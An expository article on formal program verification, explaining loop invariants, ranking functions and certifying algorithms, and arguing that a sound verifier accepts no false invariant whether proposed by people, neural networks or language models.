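# Why an unreliable invariant proposer cannot compromise a sound verifier

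## Invariants, proposers and verifiers

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. For a program with a loop, the proof almost always needs a loop invariant, which is a statement about the program's variables that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Good invariants are hard to find. For decades, programmers have written them by hand and used symbolic tools to search for them. Researchers began using neural networks for the search in the late 2010s and large language models in 2023. A program that suggests invariants is called a proposer, and each suggestion is a candidate until a second program, the verifier, has checked it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* that language models come with no guarantee of correctness. The verifier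 must therefore reject any incorrect candidates they propose.

### One small loop

A program's state consists of the values of all its variables and the point it has reached in its code. An execution is the sequence of states the program passes through from its start, and it is infinite if the program never stops. A program can have many executions because its inputs may differ between runs.

*LEMUR* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) adapts a very short program from a task in SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. The program has one variable, x, an unsigned 32-bit integer, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and wraps round to 0 beyond that. x starts at 0, and each iteration of the loop adds 4. The claim is that x is never 30. We also assume that something outside the program, such as a key press, decides before each iteration whether the loop continues, so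 it may stop after any number of iterations.

The obvious way to test the claim is to run the program. The values go 24, 28, 32, skipping 30, but a tester who stops after a thousand iterations has checked only about a thousand states. The later states matter because x wraps round to 0 after 2³⁰ iterations, a little over a billion, and then passes 30 again. With a single variable, a patient tester could keep going until the states repeat. This is impractical even for a tiny program with two independent 32-bit variables, which have 2⁶⁴ combinations of values.

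In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers on every possible input. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Mathematical induction was the only pattern of reasoning he knew that could show a loop was correct.

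A short proof by induction shows that x never equals 30 in the small loop. The statement "x is a multiple of 4" is true at the start, because 0 is a multiple of 4. If it is true before an iteration, it is true afterwards, because adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another one, and wrapping round subtracts 2³², which is also a multiple of 4. So the statement is true after every iteration, in every execution, and 30 is not a multiple of 4.

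### Hoare's rule

The general form of this argument goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out axioms and rules of inference for reasoning about programs. In the notation now usual, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the statement S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The loop "while B do S" tests the condition B, runs the body S if B is true, tests B again, and stops once B is false. To prove {P} while B do S {Q}, it is enough to find a statement I that meets three conditions (⇒ means "implies", ∧ "and", ¬ "not"):

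- The entry condition, P ⇒ I. Whatever is true before the loop makes I true.
- The preservation condition, {I ∧ B} S {I}. If I is true and the loop goes round once more, I is still true at the end of that iteration.
- The exit condition, I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. When the loop stops, I is strong enough to give the postcondition.

Li and colleagues call the three conditions establishment, preservation and post-condition, while *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calls them initiation, consecution and sufficiency. Hoare's rule of iteration contained only the preservation condition. The other two came from separate rules that let a prover replace a precondition with a stronger statement and a postcondition with a weaker one.

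In the small loop, P is x = 0, the body S adds 4 to x, and Q is x ≠ 30. The loop condition B depends on the outside world and gives no information about x, so the exit condition requires only that no multiple of 4 equals 30.

An invariant that meets the entry and preservation conditions is called an inductive invariant. The claim "x is never 30" is an invariant of the program because it is true in every execution, but it is not inductive. If x is 26, the claim holds, and the loop then adds 4, making x 30. Although the program never reaches 26, the preservation condition covers every state in which the candidate is true, including states the program cannot reach. "x is a multiple of 4" succeeds because it rules out 26 as well as 30. Much of the skill in finding invariants is choosing a statement stronger than the claim, so that each step of the loop preserves it.

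Hoare stated explicitly that the rule applies only to programs that finish. Under this reading, a loop that runs forever satisfies any postcondition. Proving that a loop stops requires a different tool, a ranking function.

### What a verifier answers

Each of the three conditions becomes a logical formula, called a verification condition, that must be true for all values of the variables. For preservation in the small loop, the formula is that for every 32-bit x, if x is divisible by 4, then so is x + 4, computed with wrap-around. Verifiers commonly pass such formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, where the theories are those of integers, real numbers, fixed-width machine numbers and the like.

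The solver searches for counterexamples. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains that one proves a formula by showing that its negation has no solution, and that any solution of the negation is a counterexample to the formula. So for "multiple of 4", the solver looks for an x that is a multiple of 4 while x + 4 is not. No such x exists, so the solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable. For the candidate x ≠ 30, the same search finds x = 26.

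Finding 26 shows that this candidate is no use as it stands, but it does not show that the program is faulty, so the claim about the program remains open. This is one reason verifiers need more verdicts than yes and no. The verifier in *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) can return three verdicts on a claim: proved, refuted and unknown. Refuted means that an actual execution violates the claim. Unknown covers everything else, including the common case in which the solver runs out of time. By default, Wu and colleagues cut off each call to the verifier after 30 seconds and count the result as unknown.

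A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true and every claim it reports as refuted is false. It is complete if it proves every true claim within its scope. Wei and colleagues require soundness but do not assume completeness, and nearly everyone who works with learned proposers does the same.

ESC/Java, a well-known checker for Java programs, is unsound by design. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, say that its builders accepted that it would sometimes miss genuine errors in order to keep it simple. That is reasonable for a tool meant to find bugs, but it would be unacceptable in one whose lack of warnings counts as a proof. Completeness, by contrast, often fails, as the small loop illustrates. Wu and colleagues report that 19 of the 24 tools participating in SV-COMP, including the overall winner, UAutomizer, could not solve the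 similar task from which they took the loop.

Unsoundness in a verifier does more harm than incompleteness. A verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. If it answered "proved" every time, it would miss no true claim, but it would be worse than useless because it would also accept every false one.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

Finding an invariant is much harder than checking one. In general the search is undecidable, as Si, Dai and colleagues, in *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, and many others note. No algorithm can take any program and any claim and always either produce an invariant that proves the claim or correctly report that none exists. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem has no general solution.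 The theorem does not apply to programs confined to a fixed number of 32-bit variables, since they have finitely many states, but finding invariants for them is still hard.

Each of the three conditions for checking an invariant concerns a single moment or a single pass through the loop's body, so none of them contains the loop itself. In *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023) work through a loop that counts one variable down and another up. They observe that all three of its checks fall within a decidable logic, for which an algorithm always reaches the right answer.

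A program from Si and colleagues shows that an invariant can be hard to find but easy to check. Its variables are unbounded integers, with x starting at −50 and y at any value. While x is negative, the loop adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The claim is that y is positive at the end. If y starts at −1,000, x falls to about −500,000 before rising again, and it is not obvious what simple statement stays true throughout. One such statement is "x is negative or y is positive". It holds at entry because x is −50. The loop body runs only when x is negative. If y is then zero or more, the new y is positive; if y is negative, the new x is the sum of two negative numbers and so is negative. The statement therefore still holds after each pass. When the loop exits, x is no longer negative, so y must be positive. LoopInvGen, at the time a leading tool for finding invariants, crashed on this program after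 1,119 calls to the solver Z3.

These checks are often routine, but not always. Conditions that multiply variables together or range over whole arrays can be too hard for a solver, and Wu and colleagues found that verifiers sometimes fail even when given a strong invariant. In such cases the verifier returns "unknown", so it remains sound.

A claim can also have many invariants that prove it, some much easier to use than others. Pinto and colleagues show a loop in which x starts at 0 and goes up by 3 while y starts at 100 and goes down by 5, until y is no longer positive. The claim is that x then exceeds y. UAutomizer's invariant for this loop is a list of 21 alternatives, 603 characters long. The equation 5x + 3y = 300 also proves the claim, and a language model found it when asked to simplify the list.

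### Guess and check

When invariants are hard to find but easy to check, a tool can guess them. Flanagan and Leino's tool Houdini did this in 2000 without any learning. Programmers would not write the annotations that ESC/Java needed, so Houdini generated candidates from the program text. It guessed that every reference was non-null, and it compared each integer field with other fields and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1, using all six comparison operators. It would guess both f < 0 and f ≥ 0 for the same field f. Flanagan and Leino considered this harmless because ESC/Java would refute at least one of the two, and Houdini kept deleting refuted guesses until ESC/Java refuted no more. The result helped find bugs but was not a proof, because ESC/Java itself was unsound.

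Researchers next used machine learning to propose invariants. In the 2010s they fitted decision trees and other classifiers to data from program runs, mostly using a fixed set of simple inequalities. Code2Inv (Si et al., 2018) did not need a fixed set. Its neural network reads the program as a graph and builds a candidate invariant piece by piece, and Z3 checks the result. Training required no known correct invariants, which would have been hard to obtain. The network learned by trial and error from Z3's results, with partial credit for the share of earlier counterexamples that a new candidate handled correctly.

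Language models made special training optional. Kamath and colleagues built Loopy, a tool that gets invariants for C programs from a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 and passes them to Frama-C, a verifier that checks annotations supplied by people or programs. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, a later paper on the same tool by Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), states the principle that "The soundness comes solely from proof checking." Wu and colleagues' system, Lemur, treats each candidate as an assumption until the verifier has proved it. With the small loop, GPT-4 consistently suggested that x is a multiple of 4, although the program contains no remainder operation; many symbolic tools build their guesses only from the operators and values they find in the program. Quokka, from Wei and colleagues, reduces the procedure to one candidate and two verifier queries. By 2026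 the approach was common enough that a survey of a single verifier, *ESBMC* (2026), included it as one feature among others, with failed candidates sent back to the model to try again.

Pinto and colleagues write that language models often produce invalid or unhelpful invariants on complex programs, and Li and colleagues describe one case in detail. Their program runs a counter j from 1 up to m and in each iteration either adds 1 to a variable a, which starts at 0, or subtracts 1 from it. The claim is that a ends between −m and m. ChatGPT-4o correctly proposed that a stays between −(j − 1) and j − 1 and that j is at least 1, but it omitted that j never exceeds m + 1. The proposed invariants were true but too weak to prove the claim when the loop exits, because they allow a final state with m = 1, j = 10 and a = 9. When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model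 replaced the correct bound on a with the claim itself, which a single iteration can break.

People make mistakes too. In an informal explanation of why x is never 30, Wu and colleagues say that x is never divisible by 3, but x starts at 0 and reaches 12 after three iterations, and both are divisible by 3. The mistake doesn't affect their proof, which uses "multiple of 4" instead. How can a proof, which is supposed to leave no room for error, rest on a guess from a source known to be often wrong?

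## Why acceptance implies safety whoever proposed the invariant

Once an invariant meets the three conditions, the claim follows by mathematical induction, and the induction does not depend on where the invariant came from. This argument is easier to state exactly in terms of states and steps alone, without Hoare's loop syntax.

### The theorem

A transition system consists of a set of states and descriptions of which states it may start in (Init), which states may directly follow which (Step), and which states must never occur (Bad). In the small loop, the states are the 32-bit values of x. The only initial state is 0, each step adds 4 to x with wrap-around, and the only bad state is 30. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. The system is safe if no bad state is reachable.

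Let I be any statement about a single state, and write I(s) when I is true of the state s. Suppose the following hold for all states s and t:

- Init(s) ⇒ I(s). Every initial state satisfies I.
- I(s) ∧ Step(s, t) ⇒ I(t). From a state that satisfies I, every step leads to a state that satisfies I.
- I(s) ⇒ ¬Bad(s). No state that satisfies I is bad.

Then the system is safe.

The first two conditions are the entry and preservation conditions of Hoare's rule. The third replaces Hoare's exit condition and applies at every moment, not only when the loop is about to stop.

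Any reachable state sₙ is the end of some execution s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is an initial state and each later state follows from the one before by a single step. By the first condition, I is true of s₀. By the second, if I is true of sₖ, it is also true of sₖ₊₁. By induction, I is true of every state in the execution, including sₙ, so by the third condition sₙ is not bad. Since sₙ was arbitrary, no reachable state is bad.

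The argument holds however large n is. It also covers executions that never stop, because each state in such an execution comes after finitely many steps. One can picture the invariant I as a boundary in the space of states, with the starting states inside, the bad states outside, and no step that crosses from inside to outside.

### The source of the invariant drops out

Write Check(I) for the three conditions taken together. The theorem then has this form:

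for every I, if Check(I), then the system is safe.

The proof relies only on the three conditions on I, so it holds regardless of who wrote I, by what method, or after how many failures. Since "the system is safe" does not contain I, the theorem is equivalent to saying that if there is some I that passes the check, the system is safe. A proposer only identifies such an I. The converse is also true. If a system is safe, the statement "this state is reachable" meets all three conditions, although there may be no way to write it in a form that a solver can handle.

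The same theorem therefore applies to a trained model, a random generator of formulas and a hostile author. Suppose the claim about the small loop is changed to "x is never 32", which is false because x reaches 32 after eight iterations. A hostile author who wants the verifier to accept this claim may submit any candidate invariant. The execution that refutes the claim passes through nine states: 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 32. If the candidate is false at 0, it fails on entry. If it is true at 32, it fails the third condition, because 32 is a bad state. Otherwise it is true at 0 and false at 32, so it must change from true to false at one of the eight steps between them, and that step breaks preservation.

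Every candidate the attacker proposes must fail one of the three checks. "x is a multiple of 4" fails because it admits 32. "x is a multiple of 4 below 32" fails because it holds at 28 but not after the next step. A contradiction such as x ≠ x fails on entry because it is false at 0, even though it implies every safety property. The same reasoning applies to any unsafe system, because every candidate fails somewhere along an execution that ends in a bad state.

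A sound verifier never accepts a false invariant, however many are proposed. Wu and colleagues' system went through 90 proposals from GPT-4 before it had a proof for one of their test programs, but a candidate that passes on the ninetieth attempt proves as much as one that passes on the first. Statistical tests are different, because a researcher who tests 90 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level should expect four or five of them to pass by luck.

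Wei and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for their tool, Quokka, showing that whenever it reports a claim as proved or refuted, the report is correct. Their proof's only premises are the verifier's answers. They applied the same check to invariants from nine language models on 866 verification problems. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, supplied 342 invariants that the verifier could prove, and the strongest, GPT-5.2, supplied 710. The verified invariants from the weaker model are just as certain as those from the stronger one.

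### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem concerns mathematical objects, whereas a verifier is a piece of software that prints "proved" on a screen. For the printed word to mean that the real program is safe, five things must be true:

1. The proof rule is valid, so that the conditions the verifier checks really do imply the claim. A rule without the entry condition would not be valid. Adding 4 preserves "x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4", and 32 does not satisfy it, so such a rule would accept the false claim that x is never 32.
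2. The verifier never relies on a candidate that it has not proved. Several tools try out a candidate as an assumption before proving it, and they must not report success while the assumption is still open.
3. The proposer cannot change the question. It supplies I and has no influence over Init, Step or Bad. If it could edit the claim, it could swap a hard one for an easy one.
4. The formulas mean what they should. The solver works on formulas and never on the program itself, so the formulas must match what the program does, including details such as wrap-around.
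5. The solver's "unsat" is right. A solver that overlooked a counterexample could let a false property through.

None of the five premises concerns the quality of the proposer. They all depend on the people who build the verifier, write the specification and connect the proposer to them. If a premise fails, the theorem no longer guarantees safety, and a proposer that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find the gap by chance.

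### Four candidates for one claim

In their worked example for the true claim, that x is never 30, Wu and colleagues imagine a language model that first proposes two candidate invariants, x mod 2 = 0 and x mod 4 = 1, where "x mod n" is the remainder when x is divided by n. With the claim itself and the invariant that finally works, there are four candidates.

| Candidate | True at x = 0? | Does adding 4 preserve it? | Does it exclude 30? | True in every execution? |
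|---|---|---|---|---|
| x mod 4 = 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| x mod 2 = 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| x ≠ 30 | Yes | No, 26 leads to 30 | Yes | Yes |
| x mod 4 = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verifier accepts only x mod 4 = 0, although two of the three candidates it rejects are true of the program. "x is even" is inductive, but it does not imply the claim, because 30 is even. "x is never 30" fails, as before, because of the step from 26.

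A rejected candidate may still be true, unless it fails on entry, where the counterexample is a real starting state. When preservation fails, the solver returns a state such as 26, which the program may or may not be able to reach. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley, who invented the IC3 model-checking algorithm, calls such a state a counterexample to induction.

Bradley gives an example of two true statements that a verifier rejects separately but accepts together. Two whole numbers x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces both of them with their sum, so x is never negative and y is never below 1. But a verifier that checks "x ≥ 0" alone will reject it, because the state x = 0, y = −1 satisfies it and leads to x = −1. It will reject "y ≥ 1" alone for a similar reason. If a proposer submits "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1", the verifier accepts it, because the two conditions together ensure that x +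 y, the next value of both numbers, is at least 1.

Patching a rejected candidate one counterexample at a time can be impractical. To fix x ≠ 30, one might also exclude 26. But 22 leads to 26, 18 leads to 22, and so on down to 2, whose predecessor is 4,294,967,294 because of the wrap-around. The patching ends only when the candidate excludes every 32-bit number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, of which there are 2³⁰. The candidate "x mod 4 = 0" excludes them all at once. So does the weaker "x mod 4 is 0 or 1", which also passes the check even though x never takes values such as 1 or 5. An accepted invariant may include any number of unreachable states as long as none of them is bad.

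### Acceptance and track records

The theorem does not justify skipping the check on a model's next invariant, though a programmer who has watched the verifier accept a hundred from the same model may feel safe doing so. Those hundred are what remained after the verifier rejected the failures, so they don't show how often the model's proposals fail.

Someone who sees only the invariants that pass the check cannot tell how often the proposer failed, or how. Kamath and colleagues gave GPT-4 a basic prompt and up to 15 attempts per program, and it produced working invariants for 237 of 469 single-loop programs. None of its attempts worked for the other 232, and the failures included invariants that used variables or functions the program did not define. The check also covers only the formula, so an invariant can pass even if the model's explanation of why it holds is nonsense.

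The theorem also covers every accepted candidate, which makes it stronger than a claim that most accepted candidates are correct. A figure such as 99% correct would describe only the candidates that one particular proposer happened to send. Another proposer might send a worse mix, and a hostile one would search for incorrect candidates that the verifier accepts. A sound verifier accepts no incorrect candidates, so the proposer's habits matter only if the verifier is unsound.

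### Fitting the tests

It is also a mistake to treat a candidate as proved because it agrees with every test run. Tools that guess invariants from test runs are older than language models. Nimmer and Ernst describe the most widely used one, Daikon, in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*. Daikon records the values of variables while a program runs on a set of tests. It then tries a fixed set of forms, such as "x equals a constant", "x lies between a and b" and "x leaves a fixed remainder when divided by b", on combinations of up to three variables. It drops a candidate as soon as a recorded value contradicts it, and reports the remaining candidates that are unlikely to be coincidences. Nimmer and Ernst call these invariants likely, not guaranteed.

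If a tester runs the small loop for 1,000 iterations, "x is a multiple of 4" and "x is at most 4,000" both agree with every recorded value, but the next iteration refutes the second statement. A verifier can distinguish them without further runs, because the second statement fails preservation at the step from 4,000 to 4,004.

Nimmer and Ernst used the checker ESC/Java to check invariants that Daikon had inferred from test runs of 11 Java programs. ESC/Java verified 530 of them and failed to verify 24, a failure rate of about 4%. But most of the programs were small textbook or course exercises, and the researchers had extended many of the test suites for the experiment. ESC/Java also treats a loop as if it ran at most once, so the 530 successes were not proofs.

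Results are much worse on larger programs. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) compared Daikon with their own tool, Oca, which gets candidate invariants from a language model. Oca inserts the candidates into the program, runs the project's existing tests, and reports any candidate that the tests evaluated at least once and never showed to be false. The researchers sampled 50 surviving invariants from each tool, drawn from six large open-source Java projects. Two of the researchers then judged each invariant without knowing which tool had produced it. They classed 38 of Daikon's 50 and 9 of Oca's 50 as true of the test runs but not of the program in general. The two reviewers disagreed on 11 of the 100 before a third settled the matter, but the gap between the tools is far too wide for that to explain. Oca did much better than Daikon, but nearly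 one in five of its sampled invariants was still wrong after passing all of the project's tests.

In one of Arvan and colleagues' examples, a method in a Java mathematics library computes a sum of squares, which cannot be negative in exact arithmetic. Both tools reported that the method's result is always at least 0, and this held in every test they had been given. For one input outside those tests, rounding made the method return about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The reported invariant was useful for finding the bug because it was what the programmers had intended. But it was false of the code, so a sound verifier would have had to reject it.

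Researchers have also used Daikon's output to grade language models. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?*, Pei and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict invariants from the program text alone. They found the predictions comparable in quality to those of a dynamic tool with access to five runs of the program. Wei and colleagues object that treating Daikon's invariants as the correct answers could cause grading errors in both directions. A model would gain credit for reproducing a false invariant from Daikon and lose credit for answering a ≥ 1 where Daikon had a > 0, although the two are equivalent for whole numbers. The objection seems right. It is reasonable to measure how well a model imitates Daikon, but a high score does not establish that any single invariant is true.

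*Learning Scalable and Precise Representation of Program Semantics* (2019) uses the same tool more safely. It also takes loop invariants proposed by Daikon as training labels for a neural network, but it treats Daikon as another untrusted proposer and keeps only the invariants that could be proved. It acknowledges that some of the discarded ones might be true.

### Certifying algorithms

The same division of labour exists outside program verification. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys more than a hundred algorithms that return each answer with a witness, which is an easily checked proof that the answer is correct. One of the oldest examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18 and supplies the numbers 4 and −5 as its witness. The user checks that 18 divides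 both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. No such witness exists for a wrong answer, so an answer that passes the check is right even if the program that found it has bugs.

The user checks a condition called the witness predicate, which relates the input, the output and the witness. A theorem guarantees that the output is correct whenever the predicate is true. In this scheme, an invariant I is the witness, the program and its claim are the input, "safe" is the output, and Check(I) is the witness predicate.

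The approach owes much to a bug in LEDA, a software library created by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. As Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) recount in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, in 1991 LEDA gained a planarity test, which checks whether a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the test had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its users can check.

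For a graph that cannot be drawn without crossings, the witness is a copy of one of two small forbidden patterns inside it. The user has to know that a graph containing such a pattern cannot be drawn without crossings, but not that every such graph contains one of the patterns, which is much harder to prove. Likewise, anyone who relies on an accepted invariant needs the short induction above, but no assurance that the proposer will always find an invariant when one exists. McConnell and colleagues also note that when a checker rejects, the answer may still be right and only the witness faulty, which is the case for x ≠ 30.

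Checkers can have bugs too. One of LEDA's checkers is for matchings, where the task is to choose as many pairs as possible from a list of permitted pairs without using anyone twice. Alkassar and colleagues report that the version in Mehlhorn and Näher's book on LEDA omitted the test that nobody appears twice. Suppose that B may be paired with A or C, and D with E. Every permitted pair includes B or D, so a matching can have at most two pairs, and the labels on B and D serve as the witness. The answer "A with B, and B with C" has two pairs and comes with the same valid labels, so the incomplete checker would accept it even though B appears twice.

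Alkassar and colleagues responded by proving the checker correct, which took three proofs. The first showed that the checker's C code tests the witness predicate, the second that the predicate implies a correct answer, and the third that the lists and arrays in the code faithfully represent the mathematical graph. Their counterparts among the premises for invariants are, in order, the solver's "unsat", the proof rule and the meaning of the formulas.

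Beyer (2025), in *Certifying Software Verification*, applies the idea to software verifiers, which can output a witness along with their verdict so that another tool can check the verdict. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt, in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, point out that with a certifying algorithm only the checker needs careful examination. That is less work for graph matchings, whose checker is a short and simple program, than for loop invariants, whose checker includes a translator from program text to formulas and an SMT solver, both far larger.

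## Ranking functions and barrier certificates

An invariant can show that a program never reaches a bad state, but not that the program ever stops. The induction behind it also needs separate steps, so it doesn't directly apply to a pendulum or a car, whose state changes continuously. For both problems, the usual proof relies on a function that assigns a number to every state, and a neural network or language model can propose this function just as it proposes an invariant. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, divides such a proof into the function and a proof rule, which lists the conditions the function has to meet. The function can come from any source, as long as it meets those conditions and the rule is valid.

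### Why a ranking function proves termination

A function f from states to numbers is a ranking function if there are a fixed lower limit c and a fixed amount δ, greater than 0, such that for all states s and t:

- Step(s, t) ⇒ f(s) ≥ c. Whenever the program can take another step, f is at least c.
- Step(s, t) ⇒ f(t) ≤ f(s) − δ. Every step lowers f by at least δ.

Suppose an execution that began in state s₀ has taken n steps and is now in state sₙ. By the second condition, f(sₙ) is at most f(s₀) − nδ. If the program can take another step, f(sₙ) is at least c by the first condition, so nδ ≤ f(s₀) − c and n is at most (f(s₀) − c)/δ. The execution therefore ends after at most one step more than that, and no execution runs forever. As with invariants, this argument does not depend on where f came from.

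For the loop "while x > 0 do x := x − 1", where x is a whole number, the function f = x meets both conditions with c = 1 and δ = 1. If x starts at 10, the formula gives an upper bound of (10 − 1)/1 + 1 = 10 steps, which is the number the loop takes.

### Halving a number

The fixed amount δ is needed because a function of real numbers can fall forever without reaching its lower limit. In the loop "while x > 0 do x := x/2", where x is a real number that starts at 1, x goes to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It never reaches 0, so the loop never stops. Yet f = x is always positive while the loop runs, and it falls at every step. If the rule required only a lower limit and a strict fall, the solver would correctly confirm both conditions, and f would be accepted as proof that the loop terminates, even though it does not.

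The candidate fails with δ in the rule because a step from x to x/2 lowers f by x/2, which is less than δ when x is below 2δ. A proposer might instead try f = log₂ x, which falls by exactly 1 at every step but has no lower bound. By the theorem, no function can meet both conditions for this loop.

Descriptions of the rule in words can easily omit the fixed amount. In an explicitly informal article, Abate describes a ranking function as a positive function that takes its minimum where the program terminates and decreases at every step. Read literally, that description fits x + 1 in the halving loop.

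Whole numbers do not have this problem, because a whole number that falls must fall by at least 1. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, explain this distinction using well-founded orders, in which no sequence can decrease forever. "Less than" is well-founded on the natural numbers but not on the rationals or the reals. If x in the halving loop is a whole number and the division rounds down, x goes from 5 to 2, 1 and 0, and the loop stops. The ranking function f = x proves that this version terminates. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, x starting from 1 eventually rounds to 0, so the loop also stops.

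Some loops need several ranking functions, or are much easier to handle with several. The survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) notes that Alan Turing used a lexicographic ranking function, a list of values compared in dictionary order, in an early demonstration of program verification. It also warns that weak versions of such functions do not clearly imply termination over the rationals or reals.

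Li, Hu and colleagues consider a loop that runs while x is positive, subtracts y from x, and then adds 1 to y. If y starts at −10, x grows before it shrinks, so x alone cannot serve as a ranking function. They use the pair (−y, x) instead. While y is 0 or less, −y falls by 1 in each iteration. Once y is positive, −y stays negative and x falls by at least 1 in each iteration until the loop ends. The rule for such pairs is that the component in use must be at least 0 and must fall, while all earlier components must be negative and stay negative.

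In their example, a language model first proposes (−y, x − 2). The verifier returns the state x = 1, y = 1, where both components are −1 although the loop has another iteration to run. Only the constant −2 was wrong, since x − 2 decreases as fast as x but drops below 0 too soon. Given the counterexample, the model replaces x − 2 with x, and the verifier accepts (−y, x).

### Neural ranking functions

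Before language models, researchers trained a small neural network for each program and used the network itself as the ranking function. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, illustrate the method on a loop over whole numbers that adds 1 to x as long as x is less than y or less than z. No linear function ranks it. For example, −x falls at every step but has no lower limit. The function max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) does work, and a network with two hidden neurons can represent it. Their tool, νTerm, finds it in four stages:

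1. The tool runs the program on random inputs and records the variables each time execution reaches the top of the loop. One run starts at x = 5, y = −3, z = 10 and ends when x is 10. Every two successive records form a training pair.
2. It trains the network on these pairs. The hidden neurons output either 0 or a positive number, and the last layer adds their outputs with weights that cannot be negative. The result is therefore never below 0, whatever the training does, so the network meets the first ranking condition by construction. For each pair the training penalty is max(f(next) − f(current) + δ, 0), which is 0 exactly when f falls by at least δ.
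3. It writes the trained network and the loop body as one formula. With δ = 1, the formula says that if x < y or x < z, then f(x + 1, y, z) ≤ f(x, y, z) − 1.
4. It asks the solver Z3 for values of x, y and z that make the formula false. If there are none, f is a ranking function for every run, including all those the tool never recorded.

A penalty of 0 after the second stage shows only that f decreases along the recorded runs, and the proof does not use the penalty. If Z3 finds a violating step, νTerm stops and reports an inconclusive result.

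As with invariants, a violating step may be one the program can never take. In another example from the same paper, i and j start equal, and each iteration of a loop raises i by 1 towards 100 and then copies it into j. The recorded values of i and j never differ, so the network may learn 100 − j as readily as 100 − i. The solver also checks states the program never reaches, such as i = 5, j = 50. An iteration from that state sets both variables to 6, so 100 − j rises from 50 to 94. The verifier can accept 100 − j only by using the invariant i = j, which must be proved separately.

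On 110 programs from two standard collections, νTerm proved that an average of 84.2 terminate over five runs, while the established tools AProVE and Ultimate proved 98 and 95. νTerm did far better than both on 14 other programs whose loop conditions are nonlinear or contain an "or", proving 13 on average, compared with 3 for AProVE and 1 for Ultimate. The researchers wrote those 14 programs to bring out differences between the tools, so the results show what the networks can express, not how often ordinary code requires it.

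*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) fed the solver's results back into training, and moved from software to hardware. Circuits are meant to run for ever, so the properties to check are claims such as "the buffer becomes full again and again". In the paper's example, a buffer fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties, and starts over. If an execution violated the claim, the buffer would never be full after some point. A function can count down to the next time the buffer is full, from 14 just after one filling to 1 at the next. Along a violating execution, this function would have to decrease at every clock cycle for ever, which is impossible.

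For the general rule, the tool builds an automaton, a small abstract machine that runs alongside the circuit. The automaton passes through certain marked states infinitely often exactly when the execution violates the claim. The ranking function must decrease on every step out of a marked state and must not increase on any other step. No execution can then visit the marked states infinitely often, so none violates the claim.

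After training, the tool rounds the network to whole-number arithmetic. The solver checks the rounded network, since checking the original would prove nothing about the rounded version. Rounding also prevents the halving problem, because whole-number values fall by at least 1 each time they decrease. The circuit has finitely many states, so the function has a lowest value. The query covers a single clock cycle. If the solver finds a cycle that violates the condition, the tool adds it to the training data and trains again. Only four tasks needed this retraining.

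The tool completed 180 of 194 tasks, against 156 for the better of two commercial tools. On one of the ten designs, VGA, training always got stuck before the penalty reached 0. The tool proved none of the ten VGA tasks, while the commercial tool proved all of them.

### Loop bounds from a language model

A language model can write a function without any training on the program at hand. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026) presents LIFT, which prompts a language model for a loop bound, which leaves more room for error than a ranking function. Xu, Chen and He define a loop bound in *Data-Driven Loop Bound Learning for Termination Analysis* as an upper limit on the number of iterations.

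A loop must stop if its number of iterations has a bound, even a loose one. When the halving loop runs on whole numbers from 1,000, it takes ten iterations, but the starting value of x is still a valid bound. One way to check a bound is to add a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 in each iteration, then prove that the counter never exceeds the bound. This is an ordinary safety claim, so invariants can prove it. The bound minus the counter is then a ranking function.

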